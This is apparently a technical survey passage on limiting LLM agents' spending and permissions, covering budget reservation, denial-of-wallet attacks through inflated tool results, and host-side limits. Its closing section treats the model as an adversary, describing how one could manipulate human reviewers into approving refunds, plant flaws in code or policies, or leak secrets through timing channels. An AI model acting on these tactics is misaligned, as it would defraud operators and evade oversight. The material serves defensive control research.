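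A cap on each conversation doesn't limit total spending, which can climb because the shop has many customers or because someone is opening conversations to run up the bill. With a cap of $0.50 per conversation, 1,000 conversations could cost $500, so the shop also needs a daily budget. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* gives the example of a single access key with limits of $10 a day and $100 a month, so that one bad day can't use up the month's budget.

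Some failures disable a spending limit. Without a database, LiteLLM can't compare total spending with the gateway's overall limit, so it logs a warning at start-up and continues to serve requests past the limit. SpendLimits refuses a request when it can't read its counter. But if it finds no price for a model, by default it issues a warning and continues without adding the full cost to the dollar budget. Prices are a weak point in general. The Claude Agent SDK estimates costs from a price list that normally comes with the software, and Anthropic warns developers not to use these estimates to bill customers or make financial decisions.

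### Reserving the money first

Suppose a run with a $1.00 cap has already spent $0.95, and its next model call will cost $0.20. A counter that checks only past spending compares $0.95 with $1.00, allows the call and then records a total of $1.15. It blocks only the call after that. If the host instead checks whether $0.95 plus the call's maximum cost fits within $1.00, it blocks the $0.20 call and the run ends at $0.95.

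Suppose a runtime adds each call's cost to a running total after the call returns, and blocks new calls once the total reaches a cap of B. An agent that makes one call at a time then spends less than B + c, where c is the cost of its most expensive call. If it can have k calls in progress at once, the bound rises to B + kc, because all k may pass the check before any of them returns. Both bounds require something that limits c, such as a maximum number of output tokens.

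To refuse the call in time, the host needs an upper estimate r of its cost:

r = (input tokens × input price) + (maximum output tokens × output price).

With invented prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a call with 20,000 input tokens and a limit of 6,000 output tokens can cost at most $0.08 + $0.12 = $0.20. Let S be the spending so far and R the sum of all open reservations. The host then works as follows:

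1. In one atomic step, it checks that S + R + r ≤ B and adds r to R. If the sum is too large, it refuses the call.
2. It sends the call, with the output limit that it used for the estimate.
3. When the response arrives, it settles the reservation by subtracting r from R and adding the actual cost c to S.

As long as c ≤ r, settlement can't increase S + R, so S never exceeds B. If the model in the example writes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs $0.10 and the other $0.10 becomes available again.

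The host will also refuse some calls that would have fit within the limit. If the run had spent $0.85, the host would still have refused this call because $0.85 + $0.20 is more than $1.00, even though the actual total would have been $0.95.

Products more often count spending after the fact than reserve it in advance, but reservation isn't purely academic. Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement* describes reserving the estimated cost of each request and adjusting it afterwards, though Hadrian is an experimental gateway that its developers say isn't ready for production.

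### Sharing a budget with sub-agents

An agent may start sub-agents that spend from the same budget. If $0.30 is left and two sub-agents each try to make a $0.25 call, both can read the balance before either spends, see that it is enough, and together spend $0.50. The shop's refund check had the same problem when two requests for A-17 arrived at once.

If the sub-agents have to reserve from the shared balance, the first reserves $0.25, leaving only $0.05 for the second. When the first call costs only $0.04, settlement returns the unused $0.21. The balance is then $0.26, so the second sub-agent can try again.

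The parent can also give each sub-agent a budget of its own. Ye and Tan require that the children's budgets b₁, b₂, … bₙ satisfy

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B,

where B is the parent's budget. If every child stays within its share, the total stays within B, and a child can divide its own share by the same rule. Ye and Tan suggest dividing the money equally, by the estimated difficulty of each subtask, or according to what the agents request. They hold back 10 to 15 per cent for coordination and surprises, and a child that finishes early returns what it didn't use.

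Dividing the money can leave amounts too small to use. If the parent splits its $0.30 into two budgets of $0.15, neither child can make a $0.25 call, although the parent could have paid for one.

### Sixty-three overruns

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects and found 63 confirmed overruns between 2023 and April 2026. Another 47 entries cover missing budget features, feature requests and borderline cases. Khan picked popular projects that either had a budget setting or had received complaints about runaway costs. Because this is a convenience sample, it can't be used to estimate how often overruns happen, but it does show that they happen in many independently developed projects.

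As a check, Khan examined 20 popular projects chosen without searching for cost problems and found candidate cases in 12. Only one person classified these cases, and Khan had read only the title and first comment for most of them.

Retry loops were the most common cause, with 27 of the 110 entries in the main catalogue, followed by poor cost reporting, with 22. Eleven entries involved agents that delegated work to several others at once. These counts are rough because a second reviewer agreed only moderately with Khan about the causes (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.44), though the two agreed closely about which type of report each entry was (0.84).

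A single user reported the largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days because Claude Code got stuck in a loop while condensing a long conversation. In a third case, a component that monitored an agent's work sent up to two million tokens to a model in one call. Developers often fixed such faults within a day or two, but only after at least one user had paid. Issue trackers are bound to show this pattern, because people seldom report an overrun that a limit prevented.

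### A budget that code can't copy

A host with correct reservation code can still overspend if part of the program bypasses it or uses an old balance. Khan wrote a library in the programming language Rust to prevent such mistakes. It represents a budget as a value of an affine type, which means that the program can use the value at most once. In simplified form, dividing 30 cents between two agents looks like this:

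```rust
let (left, right) = parent.split(15, 15)?;
start_agent(left);
start_agent(right);
start_agent(parent);   // rejected by the compiler
```

The `split` operation uses up `parent` and returns two smaller budgets. The last line tries to spend money that the program has already given away, so the compiler rejects the program. It also rejects any attempt to copy a budget. Spending also uses up the old budget and returns a new one with the remainder, so the program can't spend the old balance again. A program may discard a budget without using it, which wastes the money but can't break the cap. TACIT's capability types control which code can use a file, but code that has the file may use it repeatedly, so a budget needs a stricter rule.

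Khan tested several designs with three sub-agents that made one call each, all at the same time. Each call cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and the designs with reservations set aside 31 units per call.

| Design | Budget | Calls made, out of 3 | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
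| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The first program looks correct when read from top to bottom, but all three sub-agents check the counter before any of them records its cost. It therefore overspent in all 30 runs, while the three disciplined designs never did. Khan had turned off the model's random sampling, so the runs were almost identical. They demonstrate the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often real programs overspend.

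The third row shows the drawback of splitting. Each sub-agent received 20 units and needed to reserve 31, so none of them did any work. The low spending in the last row comes from a much shorter prompt, which Khan lists as a flaw in the comparison.

The affine type didn't cap spending any better than careful Python. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimates also stayed within budget in all 30 runs. The type helps when a programmer forgets the lock. Khan translated the faulty Python pattern into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three.

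Few developers can use this protection at present, because most of the 21 projects in the catalogue use Python and none uses Rust, though Khan connected the library to Rig, a Rust framework used in production. With a cap of $0.05, a single agent spent $0.0404 completing 22 of 40 tasks before the library refused the other 18. Khan estimated that all 40 would have cost $0.073. The type also protects a budget only within one program. If the shop runs its agents on several machines, they have to reserve from a shared database, where the Rust compiler can't check what other programs do.

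### Large reservations and hidden tokens

This arithmetic depends on the estimate being high enough. By default, Khan's library estimates the number of input tokens from the request's size in bytes, and it doubles the result for Anthropic's models. The doubling leaves only a small margin, because the undoubled estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88 on complicated tool declarations.

Reservations are large because they are set cautiously. Khan reports that they are 4 to 6 times the actual cost by default. Across 5,190 calls, the mean ratio was 6.2 and the median was 2.5, so some calls must have had very large reservations. An estimator that adapts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Counting tokens exactly reduced reservations to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the cost, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

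A reservation ties up money on a prepaid account, even though it isn't a charge. In Khan's example, a company runs 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each and has to commit $3,000 a day to cover $500 of use. A company that pays afterwards avoids this problem, but its agents will still stop before spending their full budgets.

Reasoning models create a larger gap because they write hidden text before they answer, and the provider bills for it. Khan reports that the limit on output tokens doesn't cover this text for several families of models, including OpenAI's o-series and Anthropic's models with extended thinking. The actual cost can then exceed the reservation, and the proof that S stays below B no longer applies. Khan recommends using the provider's own settings for reasoning effort or thinking tokens as the main limit, with the library as a backup. A developer can reserve extra for hidden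 tokens, but the first attempts at setting that allowance have been wrong by a factor of ten. After-the-fact counters do better because they use the provider's reported usage. Pydantic AI, for example, includes reasoning tokens in its count of output tokens.

The guarantee also assumes that the provider reports usage correctly and doesn't change its prices during a run. If the host cancels a response partway through, the final usage figure may never arrive. Khan found no overspending in 160 runs with two models and varying amounts of randomness, which suggests that the assumptions often hold for ordinary models.

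Spending limits enforced by the provider don't depend on the host's estimate, and faulty host code can't bypass them. But an account limit can't give each agent in a session its own share or cover spending across several providers. Khan recommends using it as an outer limit around the host's own budgets.

### Agent Contracts and Agent libOS

Ye and Tan treat money as one of several things to agree on before an agent starts. Their contract is a list of seven items,

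C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ),

which stand for the input, the required output, the permitted skills, the resource limits, the time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions for stopping. The resource limits might be 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5.00. A monitor outside the model adds up what the agent has used after each action, and halts it when it reaches any of the limits.

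The host also tells the agent how much of its budget is left, so that the agent can finish before the budget runs out. Ye and Tan don't rely on this, because earlier research found that models often exceed a tight token budget stated in the prompt.

In a test of delegation on 50 research topics, three agents worked in sequence under a parent budget of 100,000 tokens. The agents' budgets never summed to more than the parent's, but one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. To guarantee that total use stays within the parent budget, the host would have to stop each agent before it exceeds its own.

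In another experiment, agents with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds solved 37 of 70 programming problems, using 3,461 tokens on average. Agents with no token budget and up to six rounds solved 42, using 34,606 tokens on average. The difference in problems solved isn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The limited agents also had fewer rounds and received updates on their remaining budget, so the token limit may not explain the whole saving.

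Khan found that Agent Contracts performed as well as the Rust library under a two-cent cap, and that it refused the call that would have exceeded the cap before the call ran. But Ye and Tan describe halting an agent after the action that crosses the limit. The difference may come from how the host uses the framework. In an earlier comparison, part of the Agent Contracts software raised an error on every trial, so Khan had to bypass it and enforce the cap through separate calls.

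*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) borrows from how operating systems manage programs. Each agent is a process that can start child processes, and the runtime charges each use of a resource to the process and all its ancestors. A parent's limit therefore covers everything below it, however many children it starts, and the parent doesn't have to divide the budget exactly in advance. The limits apply to resources including model calls, tool calls, bytes read and written, processor time and memory.

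Before a model call, Agent libOS reserves one call and the maximum number of tokens that the configuration allows. It saves the reservation so that a crash doesn't erase it. Zhang distinguishes this from a preflight check, which rejects a request that is plainly too large but sets nothing aside. Two sub-agents could both pass a preflight check on the same balance and together exceed it.

When the runtime settles a reservation, it releases the reserved amount if it can establish that the operation never started. If the operation may have happened and there is no better measurement of what it spent, the runtime charges the full reserved amount. This may overcharge the agent's budget, but it prevents the agent from getting free calls because of a crash.

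Agent libOS counts calls and tokens, not dollars. One counted call may include several attempts to reach the provider, and Zhang says the counters don't represent the provider's bill. A host built on Agent libOS would need a separate price calculation to enforce a dollar cap. Agent Contracts includes an approximate limit on money.

### Spending is separate from permission

A budget limits how much an agent does but doesn't determine what it may do. In Zhang's design, an operation needs the right capability, must stay within the task's limits, must satisfy a policy or receive human approval, and must fit the budget. Zhang states that "a budget does not authorize the operation it measures", so money left over can't make up for a missing permission.

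In the shop, the cost of model calls is easy to confuse with the money the agent refunds. The model call that requests an $8,000 refund for A-17 might cost two cents. A $1.00 budget for model calls would allow that request, and so would a limit of one tool call, so the refund predicate still has to block the payment.

A budget also can't undo what the agent has already done. Suppose the agent correctly refunds $80 and then reaches its spending cap before writing to the customer. The host stops the run, but the money has gone and the customer hasn't been told. Pydantic warns that restarting from the original prompt would repeat the tool calls and their effects. Its documentation shows how to save the conversation up to the refusal and continue from there with a higher ceiling. In the shop, the predicate would block a second refund anyway, but no such rule stops the agent from sending a customer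 the same message twice.

Accounting can fail after an operation has taken effect. Agent libOS may record an operation's outcome before it settles the cost. If settlement then fails, the reservation stays on record for later recovery, and the operation's effect remains. The runtime doesn't simply repeat an operation whose outcome is unclear, such as a refund that the payment service hasn't confirmed. Restoring an agent from a saved state doesn't reverse its outside effects.

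The shop can avoid some half-finished cases by having ordinary code handle routine steps instead of the model. If code sends the confirmation after every refund, that step uses no tokens and still happens when the agent has run out of budget.

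## Can hostile tool results run up the bill anyway?

Suppose the shop's agent can also look up parcels with a tool that a courier company runs on its own server. An attacker who takes over that server can make the tool's results far longer than necessary. The shop's rules on refunds and messages don't prevent this, because the shop has approved the tool, the call is harmless and the result matches its output schema. The shop then usually pays for the model to read the same long result many times.

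### Why a result costs money after the call ends

The host resends the whole conversation on every round, so the model reads each old result again. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that carry the full history unchanged into every later round. The Model Context Protocol doesn't specify how much of a result the model has to see, but according to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), existing implementations put the complete output into the conversation.

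Let P be the number of tokens in the first prompt and T the number that each result adds, ignoring the model's own replies. The first call reads P tokens, the second P + T, and call n reads P + (n − 1)T. Over N calls, the total input is

N·P + (0 + 1 + … + (N − 1))·T = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T.

With P = 2,000, T = 3,000 and N = 20, this comes to 40,000 + 190 × 3,000 = 610,000 tokens. Only 59,000 of those tokens are distinct, so the provider bills each one about ten times on average. At $4 per million input tokens, the December 2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5, the input costs $2.44. With 40 calls, it would cost $9.68, almost four times as much.

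Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which stores the work of processing the start of a prompt so that later calls can reuse it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Opus 5.5 prices of $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it again. If every call reuses everything before it, the shop pays about $0.41 for 20 calls, which store 59,000 tokens and reread 551,000, and about $1.06 for 40 calls. The number of tokens reread still grows with the square of N, but each costs a twentieth of the normal price.

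The caching discount is easy to lose. A cache entry expires after five minutes without use, so if an employee takes ten minutes to approve a refund, the next call must store the whole history again. Changing a tool declaration partway through a conversation also normally invalidates the entire cache, because declarations come first in the prompt. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching lowered costs on all four models it tested, though caching everything, including tool results, could slow responses.

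How much of the bill comes from old results depends on the model and its prices. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that rereading cached text was the largest cost in every phase of coding work. For Kimi K3, however, Smékal (2026) found in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* that the model's output made up 2.7 per cent of the tokens but 51.1 per cent of the cost, with 96.3 per cent of input coming from the cache.

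### When an approved service turns hostile

A denial-of-wallet attack makes the victim pay for unwanted computation. The term comes from research on pay-per-use cloud services. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied these attacks on agents that call tools. In their threat model, the user has already approved a remote service, and its address, tool names, descriptions and schemas stay the same. The attacker controls only the content of the results. They can't change the user's task, the host's settings or the budget, and don't have the user's credentials for the model provider. A list of approved services doesn't stop this attack, because the service is on the list.

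Zhang and colleagues did not estimate how often attackers gain control of such services or what would motivate them. Results can also be too long without an attacker. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), which classifies ordinary bugs, includes seven issues with responses that were too large or badly divided.

A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how padding in tool results adds up. An agent had to find a document in three pages of search results. When the researchers added 400 tokens of padding to the first page only, each of the next three model calls read about 400 extra tokens. When they padded every page, the three calls read 404, 812 and 1,214 extra tokens. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, so a user who looked only at the answers would not have noticed the padding.

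The main experiment covered 243 sessions with six model families, most with inflated tool results and some with ordinary ones. Dividing each session's total input by the input of its first call gave ratios as high as 14,293. A high ratio alone doesn't prove an attack or a large loss, since the shop's 20-call example has a ratio of 305 and the ordinary sessions reached 209.

In the slightly larger set of sessions that included prices, the 69 attacked sessions cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while none of the nine ordinary sessions cost more than $0.025. The comparison isn't exact because the ordinary sessions had a different task, and these figures don't include cache discounts. A separate test included the discounts and kept every session to four turns. In that test, inflated results raised the cost by at most 31 per cent, and one type of attack didn't raise it noticeably. Most of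 the damage therefore requires long sessions. Even a long session costs little on its own, but a compromised courier could affect every conversation that uses its tool, and 1,000 conversations at $0.82 each would cost the shop $820.

The models in the main experiment, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are old, and current ones may be better at recognising a useless result. But the shop can't rely on the model to stop. In one set of 11 runs with the same model and type of attack, at least half ended without any growth in input, but one reached a ratio of 2,436. A second group's paper, *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), reported that hostile tool servers could increase the cost of a query by up to 658 times.

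### Four limits before the next model call

Zhang and colleagues put their defence in the host, between the arrival of a result and the next model call. At this point the host knows how large the next prompt will be and hasn't yet paid for it. The defence limits the size of the prompt, its growth since the last call, the number of repeated tool calls and total spending. They tested three settings:

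| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Prompt tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth between calls, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth as a multiple of the first prompt, if above 2,000 tokens | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
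| Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The spending limit blocks further calls only after a call has crossed it, so a host that needs a strict cap should reserve the money first.

In replays of 41 recorded attacks against each setting, the limits stopped every attack. The growth limit acted first in 40 of the 41. Without it, the other limits stopped five of the six types of attack two to four turns later. A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens on the prompt also stopped all six types, on average in turn 4.67, compared with turn 2.33 for an adjusted growth limit. None of 1,050 ordinary runs triggered either one, so a developer who chose the ceiling as a single simple rule would stop attacks later but would not get more false alarms.

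A replay can't show how an attacker or a model would have reacted to the limits. Zhang and colleagues therefore also constructed seven sequences to test the limits, including some that kept growth below its threshold. The moderate setting stopped all seven, after at most $0.105 of spending. In a live test with a Mistral model and MCP, the defence blocked 10 of 10 attack sessions, and the agent completed 20 of 20 benign tasks. These samples are small, and a defence that missed one attack in five would still have an 11 per cent chance of blocking all ten. The benign tasks had only four steps each, so they weren't a hard test of limits on repeated calls.

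Some products already limit the size of individual results. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code saves an MCP result of more than 25,000 tokens to a file and gives the model the file's location instead. A server can declare a higher limit for its own tools, up to 500,000 characters, so a developer planning for a hostile server should assume that maximum.

If the shop limits both T and N, it can calculate the most that results could cost. With one result per round, at most 25,000 tokens per result and at most 20 model calls, the formula gives 4.79 million input tokens, or $19.16 without caching. Lowering the limit to 5,000 tokens per result reduces the maximum to $3.96. This maximum holds whatever the courier's server sends, but it excludes the model's output, which needs its own limit.

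### Shortening the history without losing the task

The host could also remove old results from the conversation, but the agent may still need them. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling earlier results:

- The host keeps every result in full.
- The host deletes earlier results and leaves a marker that records where each came from.
- The host compresses each earlier result into a short list of facts, using fixed code and no model call.

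The agent attempted 12 tasks with each of two providers. The tasks, such as adding up or sorting values from three tool calls, required information from earlier results. With compression, the agent succeeded on 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other. With deletion, it succeeded on only 2 with each. Keeping everything gave at least 10 successes, so compression lost little or nothing. On a second set of tasks, where each result repeated the facts found so far, keeping the full history cost 21 to 30 per cent more than compression.

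Fixed code can compress a tool's results well when the facts that matter are known in advance. For the courier's tool, it could keep the parcel's status and delivery date and drop everything else. It would probably do worse on a customer's complaint, where any sentence might matter. A model could summarise the complaint, but that requires another call, and an instruction hidden in the complaint could influence the summary.

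Anthropic's *Context editing* describes deletion and model-written summaries as features developers can switch on. The deletion feature replaces old tool results with placeholders once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and by default it keeps the three most recent. Developers can exempt tools whose results the agent will need later. Because deletion invalidates the cache, they can also set a minimum number of tokens to remove. Anthropic considers summaries less suitable for tasks that need exact recall of early details. In 2025, Anthropic reported that context editing cut token use by 84 per cent in a 100-turn web search test.

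The default threshold is high for a small agent. In the shop's example, the prompt reaches 59,000 tokens on the 20th call and wouldn't pass 100,000 until the 34th. The shop would have to set a lower threshold.

Some designs avoid most of the problem by keeping tool results out of the conversation. With code actions, only the program's output needs to enter the conversation. FIDES's hidden variables should also save money as long as the model doesn't open them.

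### What public tool servers enforce

To find out whether tool servers already limit costs, Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public repositories of MCP server and connection software, then read all the code in a random sample of 95. They found a working safeguard of some kind in 17, or 17.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 11.5 to 26.8 per cent). Nine limited repeated calls, seven limited the rate of requests, five limited the size of inputs and one limited cost. Some had more than one of these, but none had all four.

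The audit covered source code, so it would have missed limits that operators set when they deploy a server. It also can't show how well hosts protect themselves. Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python library, who closed the report and replied that the host application should limit what goes back into the model's context. That seems right for this threat, because an attacker who controls a server can ignore or remove its limits. Even honest servers often lack such limits, so the host needs its own.

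### Caps that interrupt legitimate work

A hard cap limits the loss but gives the attacker another way to do harm. If the shop allows $0.50 per conversation, inflated results from the courier can use up the money before the agent deals with the complaint. The shop loses at most about $0.50, but the customer gets no answer. With a shared daily budget, the attacker could stop the agent from serving anyone for the rest of the day.

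The host can sometimes avoid ending the run by rejecting an oversized result, telling the model that parcel tracking is unavailable and letting it continue with the order record. In the document search experiment, the agent still found the right answer when the host removed the padding. This works only if the agent can do without the rejected text, or if the host can tell which part of it is useful.

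Caps can also interrupt legitimate tasks. In one test, the moderate limit of five consecutive turns with tool calls interrupted all 60 such tasks, each of which needed 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule to also consider how fast the history was growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, but they had used these tasks to design it, so it may do worse on others. The full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks, though the unchanged $0.10 spending cap stopped 7 of the 60 legitimate tasks.

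They also tried releasing money as the agent made progress. The agent started with $0.10 and could get more, up to a total of $0.16, after the host, not the model, had verified that it had reached certain milestones. With this schedule, the agent completed 22 of 24 long tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed $0.10 cap. In all nine tasks that the fixed cap interrupted, the agent had reached nine of the ten milestones. The comparison doesn't show that checking milestones helped, because the agent might have done just as well with a fixed cap of $0.16.

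Developers could set better caps if they knew what a task should cost, but costs vary even without an attack. Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same coding task could differ by up to 30 times in token use, although the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. For a given task, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. A cap that stops only the most expensive runs may therefore lose few correct answers. The agents predicted their own token use poorly. Their estimates correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most and were usually too low, so a cap based on them would stop many legitimate runs.

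A trial run gives a better estimate. Smékal ran five coding tasks 2,700 times with different descriptions and levels of reasoning effort. Predicting one task's cost from data on the other four gave a typical error of 161 per cent. Adding a single trial run of that task, which cost 11 cents, reduced the error to 36 per cent. A cap of 1.9 times the prediction would then have covered the average cost in 90 per cent of the settings. Individual runs vary around that average, so letting nearly all of them finish would require a higher cap. The study covers one model and five tasks, but the shop could do the same with a sample of its own past complaints.

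A host can also update its estimate during a run. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to predict an agent's remaining token use after each call. On average, its predictions were slightly worse than the best alternative method's before a run started, but had 27.8 per cent less error once calls had finished. They also replayed 288 recorded coding runs, using the forecasts to decide when to stop. This used 21.3 per cent fewer tokens than fixed caps while letting the same share of runs reach their recorded end. They didn't measure whether those runs had solved their tasks, and they didn't test hostile results. An inflated result would probably raise the forecast, which depends partly on the length of recent inputs. The shop could stop a run or alert an employee when the forecast rises, but it shouldn't let the forecast raise the cap automatically.

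## What remains open if the model itself is the adversary?

This section assumes that the shop has installed all these controls, that each works as specified, and that the model is trying to do harm. The table covers the refund agent's controls one at a time.

| Control | What a hostile model can still do | What the shop has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Typed declaration | Request any amount for any order, if the fields and types are right | The validator in the host |
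| Refund predicate | Refund any order once, up to its price, whether or not the customer deserves it | The check, the order and refund records, and the payment service |
| Employee's approval | Present an undeserved refund so that it looks deserved | The employee's judgement and the facts in the prompt |
| Type-checked code | Run any program that uses only the functions it has been given, including one that returns a wrong total | The compiler, the typed library and the runtime |
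| Information-flow control | Mislead a customer without using secret data, or leak a little through timing | The labels, the code that tracks them and the people who endorse data |
| Sandbox | Misuse any file, credential or connection inside it | The kernel or virtual machine monitor, the proxy and their settings |
| Budget | Do any harm that costs little, or waste the whole allowance | The counter, the cost estimates and the provider's usage reports |

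Together, the controls allow the model to do much less than any single row suggests. It can't pay $8,000 for A-17, pay $80 twice or copy the fraud notes into a message to the customer, but it can still do anything that all the controls permit.

### Many valid refunds

Suppose the shop has 500 recent orders with an average price of $80. Under Brooker's rule, a hostile model could refund all of them, at a cost of $40,000. Requiring an employee's approval would reduce the loss but probably not eliminate it. With the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, which here would mean a loss of nearly $10,000. A model that tailored each request to the reviewer might get even more approved.

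The shop could also cap total refunds at, say, $2,000 a day. The model would then need 20 days to pay out $40,000, and someone might notice before then. The cap can't be much lower if genuine complaints usually cost the shop $1,500 a day. Even with the cap, the model could spend the full $2,000 on undeserved refunds and turn away the customers who were owed money.

Turning customers away is harder to prevent than overpaying. Computer scientists distinguish safety (something bad never happens) from liveness (something good eventually does). Brooker argues that prompting and steering help an agent's liveness but are insufficient for its safety. His box has the opposite limitation, since it can block a bad refund but can't make the model pay a good one. The shop would need a separate process for that, such as ordinary code that sends an employee every complaint still open after two days.

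The model can also do permitted work badly. Odersky and colleagues list correctness among TACIT's non-goals, since an agent that performs only safe operations "may still produce wrong results". If the shop's agent reports an invoice total that is 5 per cent too high, the type checker and the sandbox won't detect the error, and the shop may overpay a supplier.

A coding agent's permitted output is itself a program. Even if the agent never leaves its project folder, the company later runs the code it wrote, often with access to customer data that the agent never had. Odersky and colleagues cite earlier research that found security vulnerabilities in a significant fraction of the code produced by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Such flaws can occur without anyone intending them, but a hostile model could choose where to put them, so the company has to review and test the code as well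 as confine the agent.

### Do the model's intentions still matter?

One view is that it hardly matters whether the model is an adversary, because a limit like Brooker's holds either way. Odersky and colleagues want the model to act in a safe medium, instead of trying to make the model itself trustworthy.

They also defend treating agents as adversaries against the objection that this is too strict because frontier models already resist many injections. They expect companies to run hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, and at that scale simple mistakes are very likely to cause serious vulnerabilities. A limit designed for an adversary also stops those mistakes.

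The case against this view is that every permission that makes an agent useful can also be used to do harm. An agent can't resolve complaints without being able to pay refunds, or fix bugs without being able to edit code. Narrowing permissions makes agents less useful, as the large drop in completed tasks under ELBA's policies showed. A company that finds its agent too restricted will be tempted to widen its permissions, which also increases the worst harm the rules allow.

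Which view is right depends on whether the shop can measure the harm and tolerate the worst permitted case. Refunds are easy to count, so if the shop can afford to lose $2,000 a day until it notices a problem, it can limit its losses without knowing whether the model is adversarial. The harm in a message or a software patch depends on its meaning, which no simple predicate can measure. Whether the model is adversarial still matters in those cases, and the shop needs competent reviewers or good evidence about the model itself.

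### Policies that a model wrote

The discussion so far has assumed that the policies are correct. In practice, they may be incomplete, and a language model may have written them. Brooker says that most people don't want to learn Cedar, so Amazon's policy product also accepts rules in ordinary English and converts them to Cedar. Conseca, a research system that Zhou and colleagues mention, uses a separate language model to write policies. Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents could help write typed tool declarations, because people review these before the agent starts. If so, the protection depends on how well people review them.

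There is evidence that models often write formal statements that look right but mean something else. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect several examples in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that expertise is still needed, but the results come from other research groups. In one study, 89.5 per cent of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. In another, some of the program specifications that models wrote accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

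Translating a false statement into Lean can make it provable. In one example, researchers gave a model the step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", which is wrong because the answer is 45. The model translated it into Lean and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible premise.

A refund policy can have the same fault:

```
deny issue_refund(order, amount) if
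    amount > price(order)  and  refunds(order) < 0
```

This rule never denies anything, because the number of refunds is never negative, even though it looks like a limit on refunds. A solver could detect that the condition is impossible. The shop could also test the policy on the three calls for A-17 from its original rule, and would find that it allowed all three. These checks work less well against omissions, because if nobody thought to prohibit something, there may be no rule to analyse and no test that would fail.

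The published error rates come from mathematics and program specifications, so they don't predict how often a model would get an access policy wrong. They also describe honest mistakes, whereas a hostile model would look for the omissions that reviewers are least likely to notice. Having it check its own policy would provide little protection.

### Tools that change after approval

A policy can also become wrong because a tool changes. A tool server may behave well until the user approves it and then change what it offers, which security researchers call a rug pull. Odersky and colleagues cite a security audit of MCP that demonstrated this. A host can store a fingerprint of each approved declaration and require a new approval if anything in the declaration changes.

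The fingerprint covers only the declaration, so the operator can change the program behind it without changing the name, description or schema. If the shop runs its own copy of the server, it can pin the version and review each update. It can't do this with a service that someone else hosts, so it has to limit what it sends there and treat the results as untrusted.

Brooker notes that his box depends on tools having no unexpected side effects that an agent could trigger. He thinks much of the work of preventing such side effects has already been done for cloud services, because their designers generally assume that clients may be hostile. That is reassuring if the danger is the shop's own agent, but it doesn't protect the shop from a service that is hostile or that someone else has taken over.

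### Leaks through time and termination

A covert channel carries information through something not designed for communication, such as how long a program takes or whether it finishes. Odersky and colleagues explicitly exclude both from TACIT's guarantee. They acknowledge that an agent could in principle leak one bit of a secret by making the running time depend on that bit.

An error while a program processes a secret might also reveal something about the secret. TACIT turns errors into ordinary values, so the program can seal them in the same wrapper as the secret. It can't wrap a delay this way because a delay isn't a value.

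A single bit may reveal whether the staff suspect a customer of fraud, and repeated runs can reveal more. If an observer can distinguish n outcomes on each run, k runs reveal at most k · log₂ n bits. With two outcomes, 256 runs can reveal up to 256 bits, the length of a common type of encryption key. The model gets the result of each program it submits and can then submit another, so limiting the number of runs also limits how much it can learn this way.

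Computer scientists have studied covert channels since the 1970s, and the theory explains why they are hard to close. Noninterference, the property that Garby and colleagues proved for their language, comes in several strengths. Weaker versions let secrets affect whether a program finishes. A stronger version forbids this, and a still stronger one also forbids secrets from affecting how long the program takes.

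No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish. A checker that fully closes the termination channel must therefore reject some harmless programs, for example by permitting only loops with a fixed number of steps. The host can close the timing channel by releasing every answer after the same fixed delay, but then each answer takes as long as the slowest one permitted, and the host must also hide whether a program missed the deadline.

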